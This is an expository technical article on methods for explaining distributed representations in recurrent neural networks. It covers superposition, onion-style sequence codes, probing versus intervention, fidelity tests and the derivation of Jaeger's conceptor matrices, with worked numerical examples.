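# Methods for explaining distributed representations in recurrent neural networks

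## Recurrent networks and the two ways of coding a concept

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This list holds all the information the network still has from earlier in the sequence. A single number seldom corresponds to something a person would name. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and each number takes part in many such patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation, and they have several ways of describing one in readable terms. Conceptor matrices measure the region of states that a network visits. Other methods find states at which the network comes to rest, turn the network into a small machine with a few discrete states, or split each hidden state into parts. Logic tensor networks instead give each concept its own named component before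 training begins.

### The update rule

A simple recurrent network has N units. At time step n each unit has an activation, a number between −1 and 1, and the vector x(n) collects all N of them. One rule produces the next vector from the current one:

$$x(n+1) = \tanh(W x(n) + W_{in}\, p(n) + b)$$

The input that arrives at that step is p(n). The N × N matrix W holds the strengths of the connections between units, W_in holds those from the input to each unit, and b (the bias) is a constant added to each unit's input. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) uses this rule throughout, but labels the input p(n+1) instead of p(n). A second equation, y(n) = W_out x(n), gives the output from the activations.

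Take two units with these weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network starts at x(0) = (0, 0) with input p(0) = 1. Because the old state is zero, the first unit receives 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the second receives −0.5. After tanh, x(1) = (0.80, −0.46). The next input is p(1) = 0. The first unit receives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.1, which is about 0.69, and the second receives 0.3 × 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.46, which is about −0.04. After tanh, x(2) = (0.59, −0.04).

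The second input was zero, but the state after it still depends on the first input, and this dependence is the network's only memory. If the first input had been −1, the same two steps would have ended at (−0.42, 0.06).

The vector x(n) is the hidden state. The state space contains all possible hidden states and has one dimension per unit; for a tanh network, it is a cube with sides running from −1 to 1. A network processing one pattern, or one kind of input, visits only part of this space, and the points it visits form a state cloud. Jaeger drove a 100-unit network with a sine wave whose period was about 8.83 steps, discarded the initial states, and kept the next 1,000 as the sine wave's state cloud. A random pattern that repeated every five steps gave a much simpler cloud, because the network cycled through just five states.

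### Trained networks and reservoirs

In most recurrent networks, training adjusts every weight. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Xu and Song, 2025) describes the usual procedure, backpropagation through time, which makes one copy of the network per time step, chains the copies together, and passes the output error backwards along the chain to find how each weight contributed. The error signal is multiplied by another factor at every step back, so over long stretches it tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. Two widely used designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), ease the problem with gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept at each step.

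The designer of a reservoir, also known as an echo state network, draws W, W_in and b at random and leaves them fixed. Training sets only the output weights W_out, by ordinary linear regression. This works if the network has what Jaeger calls the echo state property: the influence of the starting state dies out, so the current state eventually depends only on the input. Scaling W suitably ensures this. To store patterns in a reservoir, however, Jaeger recomputes W, again by regression. A reservoir is a clean test case for explanation because nobody designed or trained its internal connections to mean anything, so any structure in its state cloud comes from the input and the random wiring.

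### Recurrence in the models of 2026

Most large language models are transformers. Their attention layers keep a separate record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and search those records at each step, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Many recent models replace most of these layers with recurrent ones, whose state has a fixed size. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, describe a model in which three layers of every four are recurrent. The state of such a layer is a matrix S, with the update

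$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and two gates, α and β, between 0 and 1. It first multiplies the old state by α. Then it looks up the value stored under k, subtracts it from v, and writes a fraction β of the difference back. In the team's own comparison of three 25-billion-parameter models, the recurrent hybrid averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for a model with attention in every layer.

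Kimi Delta Attention, a closely related method, gives each row of the state matrix its own fading rate (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses it in 69 of 93 layers. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, keeps all 69 of these layers. A few language models, including Falcon Mamba and xLSTM, have no attention (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026).

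These recurrent layers hold information about the current question as well as background. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced one recurrent block's output at the last position with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, so the state holds information about which word the question concerns.

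A matrix state can be written out as one long vector, which makes it a hidden state like any other, with a state space and state clouds. But for a given token, the new rule is linear in the previous state, with no tanh around it, so a method whose reasoning depends on the tanh rule needs reworking before it applies.

### The shape of a state cloud

Several later formulas need a compact description of a cloud's shape, and the correlation matrix supplies one. Put the L recorded states side by side as the columns of a matrix X and compute

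$$R = \frac{1}{L} X X^\top$$

The entry in row i and column j of R is the average product of the activations of units i and j. It is large when the two units tend to be strongly active together with the same sign, and near zero when their products cancel out. Because R is symmetric, it has N perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that R stretches without turning. The stretching factors σ₁, σ₂, … are never negative. The eigenvectors are the axes of an ellipsoid around the cloud, with lengths set by the σ's. This is principal component analysis, with one difference described below.

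Four states of a two-unit network are enough to see it: (0.6, 0.6), (−0.6, −0.6), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). They give

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first axis runs along the diagonal where both units have the same value, with σ₁ = 0.36. The second runs along the diagonal where they have opposite values, with σ₂ = 0.04. So 90% of the activity lies in the first direction, although the two units are equally active. Jaeger calls the σ's axis lengths, but strictly each is a mean squared distance from the origin along its axis. The typical distances are the square roots, 0.6 and 0.2, but the conceptor formulas use the σ's themselves.

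Unlike the usual method, Jaeger's does not subtract the average state first. Subtracting it would turn R into the covariance matrix. In the example the average is zero, so the two matrices are the same. But when a bias shifts the whole cloud of states away from the origin, the longest axis of R may point at the centre of the cloud, regardless of how the states scatter around it.

For the pattern that repeated every five steps, Jaeger found exactly five axes of non-zero length out of 100. For the sine wave, all 100 axes had non-zero length, but the lengths fell off roughly exponentially, so a few directions held nearly all the activity. Those directions generally combine multiple units, as the diagonals do in the small example.

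### Localist and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definitions. In a local representation, now more often called localist, each entity has one computing element of its own. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Both conditions are necessary for a distributed representation. If a hundred concepts each had five units of their own, every concept would be a pattern over several units, but no unit would represent more than one concept, so the code would still be localist, with redundant units.

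d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, draw the line from the side of logic. For them a concept is localist when it has its own identifier, usually a discrete one, and distributed when a vector of continuous values denotes it. Their version has the advantage of covering symbols in a program as well as units in a network, and they point out that a neural network can be localist too. It fits less well at one edge, since a pattern of zeros and ones shared among many concepts is distributed by the 1986 definition without being continuous. The 1986 definition is the safer one for hidden states, with "unit" widened to "unit, symbol or component" on the localist side.

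Four coloured shapes show the contrast. The table codes them once in localist form and twice in distributed form.

| Object | Localist, four units | Distributed, one unit per feature (red, blue, circle, square) | Distributed, two mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.9, −0.3 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 0.3, 0.9 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | −0.3, −0.9 |
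| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | −0.9, 0.3 |

In the feature code, each object activates two units and each unit is active for two objects, so the code is distributed for objects. It is localist for colours, because "red" has its own unit. Whether a code counts as distributed therefore depends on which concepts one asks about. In the last column, the colours don't have their own units either. The first unit's value is 0.9 for one red object and 0.3 for the other. Colour can still be recovered exactly, but only by someone who knows the right weighted sum. Twice the first unit's value plus the second's is 1.5 for both red objects and −1.5 for both blue ones. An informal note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal on interpreting neural networks, borrows a similar set of coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989), who arranged the possibilities in four grades from local to highly distributed.

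The terms "sparse", "dense" and "high-dimensional" are often used in place of "distributed", but they mean different things. A sparse code has few units active at a time, a dense code has many active at a time, and a high-dimensional code has many units, whether active or not. A localist code for 10,000 words is high-dimensional and as sparse as a code can be. The two mixed units in the table form a dense, distributed code in two dimensions. Sparse codes can also be distributed. If any five of 100 units can be active together, there are about 75 million possible patterns, and each unit is active in a twentieth of them.

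Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* compares dense, sparse and local codes. It rates dense codes very high for the number of states they can represent and for fault tolerance, but low for the number of associations they can store. Dense codes also make learning slow, suffer strong interference and can hold only one item at a time. Sparse codes rate high for the number of both states and associations, allow fast learning and can hold several items at once. Local codes allow the fastest learning and have no interference, but they do not generalise or tolerate faults.

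### What distributed codes are good for

Hinton and colleagues name three virtues of distributed codes. Memory works by reconstruction, so part of a description can bring back the whole item; new knowledge carries over automatically to similar cases; and the network can adjust to a changing environment, because a new concept needs no new unit. They also argue that distributed codes get more precision from the same number of units. In their example, units record the position of a point, and each unit switches on when the point falls inside its zone. If each unit has one small zone and the zones don't overlap, precision in a k-dimensional space grows only as the kth root of the number of units. With large overlapping zones of radius r, precision grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code as a whole 32 times as precise,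 even though each unit is less precise on its own. The gain disappears when many points are present at once, and the chapter's rough rule is that zones should be no wider than the usual spacing between points. Superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, is a related way to represent more with the same number of units.

A distributed network generalises because similar concepts share units. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, and liking onions becomes associated with the units that distinguish chimpanzees. A localist network needs an additional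 process to generalise in this way, such as activation that spreads between neighbouring concepts. Sharing units is harmful when the items are unrelated, an effect called interference.

The chapter's evidence on tolerance of damage comes from a simulation in which a small network learned to map 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, with many middle units active for each word. It reached 99.9% correct. With one middle unit removed, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests, and the failures were spread over several words. If each word had its own unit, removing one unit would have completely lost one of the 20 words. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. In another test, adding noise to all the middle layer's connections cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. Performance recovered much faster during retraining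 than it had improved during the original learning, and even words left out of the retraining improved substantially.

According to the same chapter, the advantage of a localist code is that a unit standing for one concept acts as a "handle" that can be given a name, and whoever built the network can tell what that part represents. Bowers, quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, describes distributed codes as those in which no single unit belongs to a given word, object or person. Connectionist cognitive scientists often treat this condition as a mark of their approach. Anyone trying to read a distributed hidden state has to start from patterns across units, because the individual units carry no labels.

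## Why distributed representations resist interpretation

Anyone who runs a recurrent network can record every weight and every activation at every step. So Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque. Hidden states are complex for several reasons. Single units respond to many things, the unit axes may be arbitrary, features can outnumber units, some codes do not use directions at all, and feedback changes what a direction does over time. Each claim is true of some networks and holds less well for others.

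### Single units respond to many things

The simplest way to interpret a network is to pick one unit, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. Often these inputs fall into several unrelated groups, in which case researchers call the unit polysemantic.

Some units are readable, though. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the units of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation, although nobody had trained the networks to have such units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports single-feature and polysemantic units in the same layer. Individual units are therefore typically hard to interpret, but a search for readable ones can succeed.

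A coherent pattern among the inputs that most strongly activate a unit is weak evidence that the unit matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which such patterns appeared about as often for random directions as for real units. Units that are not selective on their own may also carry information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters excluded every individually selective neuron and could still decode the task from the rest. They recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a direction or a population, as a hypothesis to test.

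### The axes may be arbitrary

In one kind of network, the search for meaningful units has no basis at all. Remove the tanh from the update rule, so that the network is linear:

$$x(n+1) = W x(n) + W_{in}\,p(n) + b, \qquad y(n) = W_{out}\,x(n)$$

Take any rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, and define a new state z(n) = Q x(n). Multiplying the update by Q and inserting QᵀQ between W and x(n) gives

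$$z(n+1) = (QWQ^\top)\, z(n) + (QW_{in})\,p(n) + Qb, \qquad y(n) = (W_{out}Q^\top)\, z(n)$$

This is another linear network with different weights and activations. If it starts from the rotated starting state, it produces the same output as the original for every input.

Suppose two units each store one input, the first fading by a factor of 0.9 per step and the second by 0.5. Each unit has an obvious meaning. Now rotate by 45°:

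$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad QWQ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both units now respond to both inputs. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the state is (0.71, 0.71) and then (0.64, 0.64), where the original network had (1, 0) and then (0.9, 0). Because the output weights are rotated too, the two networks produce the same outputs. Whether "unit 1 stores the first input" is true therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the network.

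Rotation turns the state cloud without changing its shape, because the correlation matrix R becomes QRQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. But in a linear network, any invertible matrix can replace Q if its inverse replaces Qᵀ in the transformed weights. Such a matrix can also stretch the cloud, so even the direction that carries the most activity depends on the choice of coordinates.

The tanh network is different because tanh acts on each unit separately. Applying tanh to the vector (2, 0) gives (0.96, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives (0.68, 0.68). Rotating first and then applying tanh gives (0.89, 0.89). Because the results differ, the rotated network is no longer equivalent to the original. For tanh, the only rearrangements that always preserve equivalence are reordering the units and flipping their signs. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a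 similar restriction for three other common activation functions, which allow only reorderings (plus a rescaling in one case).

This makes the unit axes special, but concepts need not lie along them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether they tend to. Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using an activation function that applied tanh along a chosen set of directions instead of the unit axes. He then swept a narrow cone around activation space and counted the activations inside it. After training, activations clustered around the chosen directions and not around the unit axes. Before training, they clustered around neither. Bird also found some units that responded to a single recognisable category. Only the choice of directions could have produced the clustering, so the experiment is good evidence that a tanh-like function causes representations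 to move towards its own axes. The effect varied between planes. In some, the cone contained around 90% of the data at its peak, and in many it contained almost none. The experiment also did not include recurrent networks.

The rotation argument partly applies again to the recurrent layers in current language models, whose update is linear in the previous state. If Q rotates the matrix state S together with every key and every lookup vector, the update rule given earlier keeps its form. The rows of S therefore have no privileged axes, although the steps that compute the keys may. Kimi Delta Attention breaks this symmetry with its separate fading rates.

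### More features than units

Even the right choice of axes may not make a representation interpretable. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents with some strength, such as "inside a quotation". An N-dimensional space can hold at most N mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than N features as directions, some of them overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another, which is a form of interference. Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

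They work through the case of three features in two units. The three directions sit at 120° to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, the decoder takes the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Active features | Hidden state | Dot products | Reading |
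|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, but recovers two active features at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and produce the same state as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes the state, so strengths of (2, 1, 1) produce the same state as (1, 0, 0).

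The scheme works well when features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active together on one input in a million, and at least two on about three in ten thousand. These occasional overlaps are the drawback of representing three features with two units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold, and a linear decoder can read, may grow exponentially with the number of units.

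How well an observer can recover features also depends on the decoder. For example, suppose a single unit holds f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A decoder that interprets positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ is wrong only when both features are active, so it becomes nearly perfect as they become rare. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. Someone who tried only a linear decoder would conclude that the features were poorly represented.

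The evidence for superposition in real networks is weak. Polysemantic units are usually taken as a sign of it, but the 45° rotation above also produced units that responded to both inputs, even though the two directions were perpendicular and did not interfere. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotation. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. If it is true, principal component analysis cannot recover all the directions a network uses, because it returns at most N. Researchers usually turn to sparse autoencoders instead, which learn a dictionary with more directions than units.

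### Codes that are not directions

Features in superposition are still directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent every feature they use as a direction from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. A well-known counterexample to the strong claim comes from recurrent networks.

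Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read a random sequence of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat it. While repeating, each network received its own previous output as input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of test sequences without error, and those with 128 or more repeated essentially all of them. The hidden state at the end of reading has to hold the whole sequence, and the researchers investigated how it distinguishes the positions.

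The team tested the natural guess that each position has its own subspace, or set of directions. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced the values in some positions' dimensions with values from a run on a different sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with exactly those symbols changed. They did the same for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right sequence for both kinds of subspace and for a third kind of edit based on magnitude.

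| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The idea for the third edit came from how the gates behaved. In a large network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which set aside some units for each symbol. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the previous symbol.

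A toy example shows how scale can encode position. Let symbol a have the vector (1, 0) and symbol b the vector (0, 1), and let the scales for three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a produces the state (1.01, 0.1). The first component is largest, so the network outputs a. Once a comes back as input, the network can subtract it at full scale, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second component is now largest, so the network outputs b. Subtracting b at a scale of 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), which is a at the third scale. The first unit's value of 1.01 combines the first and third symbols, and neither position has its own direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off layers.

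Their edit changes the symbol at position j by adding a scaled difference of two learned symbol vectors to the state h:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{new} - e_{old}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The sign ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication, and g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each unit. With γ and β fixed at 1, which removes the exponential shrinking, accuracy dropped to 21%. Linear and non-linear decoders trained on the states of the 64-unit networks failed when they had to output the whole sequence at once, while decoders that peeled off one symbol at a time succeeded. A small network may settle on such a code because a separate direction for each of thirty symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion code needs only 30.

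Only the smallest networks depended on the onion code, which suits a sequence that the network will read out in order, not a memory with access to any item at any time. Two later papers also revise this account. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined an LSTM with 128 hidden units that repeats English words phoneme by phoneme. A phoneme's contribution to the state shrank with position, as in the onion, but it also rotated, so the same phoneme had nearly perpendicular directions early and late in a word. An edit that combined shrinking with rotation, which they call a spiral, turned real words into the intended non-words 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the onion edit and 17% for the better of two subspace edits. Adding the same rotation to the onion's own formula made it slightly worse, so the gain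 did not come from extra parameters. This evidence comes from a single trained network.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, question whether such codes are fundamentally non-linear. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 256 units, to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. Linear decoders could not fully read some of the GRU and LSTM states. Yet Zhang and McCoy could rebuild the states as a sum with one term for each symbol-position pair, and when they gave the rebuilt states to the network's decoder, it produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The onion is also a sum of this kind, but reading it requires a non-linear decoder, so whether it refutes the hypothesis depends on whether "linear representation" refers to how a state is built or how it is read. Under either definition, someone using a linear decoder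 faces the same practical difficulty. Zhang and McCoy did not test networks as small as the ones that relied on the onion.

Lee and colleagues sensibly conclude from conflicts like this one that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. In the GRU experiments, changing the number of units was enough to change the code, even though the task and architecture stayed the same.

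### Feedback changes what a direction does

An onion state yields its first symbol now and its second one step later. More generally, because each state feeds into the next, activity that has no influence on the current output can control a later one. In a two-unit linear network whose W rotates the state by 90° per step and whose output is the first unit, starting from (0, 1) gives the outputs 0, −1, 0, 1, which then repeat. The second unit has no effect on the first output, but the second output is that unit's initial activity with the sign reversed.

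Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026), who trained small recurrent networks to reproduce each input after a fixed delay. With d features and a delay of τ steps, the state must distinguish d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. In linear networks whose output discards negative values, the direction representing an input rotated at every step. It pointed away from the output direction until the input was due, which kept the input out of the output, and then aligned with it. A label that assigns one fixed direction to feature A would therefore be wrong at most ages. The two-unit solutions retained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. These were selected solutions, and between 8% and 54% of the trained networks had these geometries.

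The objection is that the update rule does not change, so the same complete state, followed by the same inputs, always leads to the same outputs. Only the effect of a direction taken in isolation changes, and an analysis that follows the state through the update rule, such as fixed-point analysis, can account for that. Some networks may also represent information the same way over time. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a study of more than 35,000 trained networks, reviews three ways of holding a memory over a delay: steady activity in some of the units, groups of units that fire one after another, and a repeating loop of states. With steady activity, a direction can keep one meaning throughout the delay.

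However, recording the states may not reveal the feedback. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) optimised networks to hold a memory with as little activity as possible. The most efficient networks had long, chain-like connections with feedback, which involved many dimensions of the weights, but their activity stayed within a few dimensions. A state cloud from such a network would show little of the structure that produced it, which limits any method that starts from the cloud, including conceptors.

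### Decoding a concept does not show that the network uses it

If a classifier trained on recorded hidden states (a probe) can tell with 99% accuracy whether a sequence began with a red object, the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, in a network with two units that are not connected to each other and output weights (1, 0), the second unit could store the colour perfectly without affecting the output.

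In reservoir networks, random connections make recent inputs recoverable from the state before anyone has fitted the output weights, so the information is present before any output uses it. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for networks without recurrence. They prove that in suitable random one-layer networks, a linear decoder can approximately detect whether any two input features are both active, without any training to represent those combinations. Hu and colleagues point to trained language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and to evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much a property affects the model's behaviour.

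A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe did not test for. The 64-unit GRUs repeated 97% of sequences correctly from states that a linear probe could not read. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

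To show that a network uses the information in its state, experimenters have to intervene by changing that information and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The experiment in which a transplanted recurrent state redirected a language model's answer was an intervention of this kind. But interventions can mislead, and Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed the circuits downstream, so its effect was larger than the region's own contribution. Interventions can also hide a region's role, since other parts of a network can compensate for its loss.

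An edit can evidently succeed even when the theory behind it is not the best description of the network. In the GRU experiments, the magnitude edit worked 94% of the time on networks with 1,024 units, even though these networks keep each position in its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit's flexible scales can imitate the large networks' gates closing in turn.

### Four tests of an explanation

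Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder finds a trace of the feature in the state. The next two are that a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value accurately, and that a method recovers its direction. The two after that are that a reconstructed state can replace the real one without changing behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. The highest is that the account predicts the results of interventions not used to fit it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another, and none of the levels covers whether a person can understand the result. Four tests address these questions for whole explanations, and they apply equally to a matrix, an automaton and a set of logical rules.

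Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation predicts the same output as the network. It measures agreement with the network rather than with the correct answers, so a faithful explanation reproduces the network's mistakes. Fidelity needs to be compared with a baseline. If a network outputs "no" for 95% of inputs, the explanation "it always outputs no" has a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity also needs to be measured on inputs that were not used to build the explanation, because an explanation with enough free parameters can memorise the ones that were.

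To test whether part of the state has the causal effect described in an explanation, researchers change that part and check whether the output changes as predicted. A change in the output isn't enough, since a large enough disturbance anywhere in the state will cause one. In a good experiment, researchers state the expected output in advance and compare the edit with a control, as Csordás and colleagues did when they removed the exponential scale.

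An explanation is meaningful to a person if they can name its parts and use the names to predict what the network will do on inputs they have not seen. Names chosen from a few strong examples do not meet this standard, because random directions often yield coherent examples too.

Completeness is how much of the network's state and behaviour an explanation covers. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the sum of symbol-position pairs accounted for about 94% of the variation in the hidden states. The decoder worked almost perfectly without the remaining 6% when copying and reversing, but that 6% could matter for another task.

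An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail the others. An exact copy of a network has perfect fidelity and leaves nothing out, but it is no easier to understand than the original. A single unit that tracks quotation marks may have a clear meaning and affect the output, but account for almost nothing else the network does.

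## Conceptor matrices as descriptions of a set of states

A conceptor describes the region of state space that a network visits, so it can be informative even when no single unit or direction has a meaning. Jaeger builds one in four steps. First, drive the network with a pattern and discard the early states. Second, record the next L states. Third, compute their correlation matrix R. Finally, choose a positive number α, the aperture, and compute

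$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. Multiplying a state by the conceptor C, an N × N matrix, leaves it almost unchanged along the cloud's long axes and shrinks it along the short ones.

### Deriving the formula

Jaeger defines C as the matrix with the lowest value of a cost that has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \big\langle \lVert x - Cx \rVert^2 \big\rangle + \alpha^{-2} \lVert C \rVert^2$$

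The angle brackets denote the average over the recorded states, and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of C. The first term measures how much C distorts the states in the cloud and is zero if C is the identity. The second term penalises large entries and is zero if C is zero. The aperture sets the balance between the two terms.

The average in the first term depends on the states only through R. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the cost is

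$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \mathrm{tr}\big(R - CR - RC^\top + CRC^\top\big) + \alpha^{-2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(CC^\top\big)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to C to zero gives

$$-2R + 2CR + 2\alpha^{-2}C = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad C\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I) = R$$

R has no negative eigenvalues and α⁻² is positive, so the matrix in brackets is invertible, and multiplying by its inverse gives the formula. The function being minimised is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, so the formula gives its only minimum. The problem is ridge regression with the states as both the inputs and the targets.

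C has the same axes as R. Along an axis of length σ, the problem reduces to choosing one number, the gain s, that minimises (1 − s)²σ + α⁻²s². The solution is

$$s = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \alpha^{-2}}$$

The gain is at least 0 and less than 1, and it equals one half when σ = α⁻². The aperture therefore sets a soft threshold for how much activity a direction needs before the conceptor keeps most of it.

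Take a two-unit cloud with R = diag(1, 0.1), so the first axis carries ten times as much activity as the second. With α² = 10, the threshold α⁻² is 0.1. The gains are 1/1.1 = 0.909 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the state (1, 1) becomes (0.909, 0.5). Other apertures give different gains for the same cloud:

| α² | Gain on the long axis | Gain on the short axis | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.295 |
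| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.705 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The quota is the average of the gains, tr(C)/N, and it measures how much of the state space the conceptor occupies. At a large aperture, the pattern that repeated every five steps in a 100-unit network has a quota of almost exactly 0.05, because its cloud has five axes of non-zero length. The sine wave's cloud has 100 such axes, so its quota rises towards 1 as the aperture grows. Interpreting a quota therefore requires knowing the aperture.

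The term "aperture" comes from photography, where a wider lens opening lets in more light. Similarly, raising the aperture from 1 to α has the same effect as multiplying every recorded state by α. An analyst can recover R from a conceptor and its aperture using R = α⁻²C(I − C)⁻¹, and can therefore change the aperture later without the original states.

### Comparison with components, projections and directions

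Principal component analysis finds the same axes as a conceptor if the average state is not subtracted first. It returns a list of directions and their lengths, and the analyst decides how many to keep. A conceptor replaces that cut-off with a gradual gain for each direction and combines the directions and gains into one matrix that can be applied to a state.

A hard projection keeps some directions whole and removes the rest, so all its gains are 1 or 0. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, whereas a conceptor with a gain of 0.5 in some direction leaves a quarter of that component after two applications. As the aperture grows, the conceptor of the five-step pattern approaches a hard projection onto five directions. The sine wave's conceptor approaches the identity, which keeps every direction and so cannot distinguish the sine wave's states from any others.

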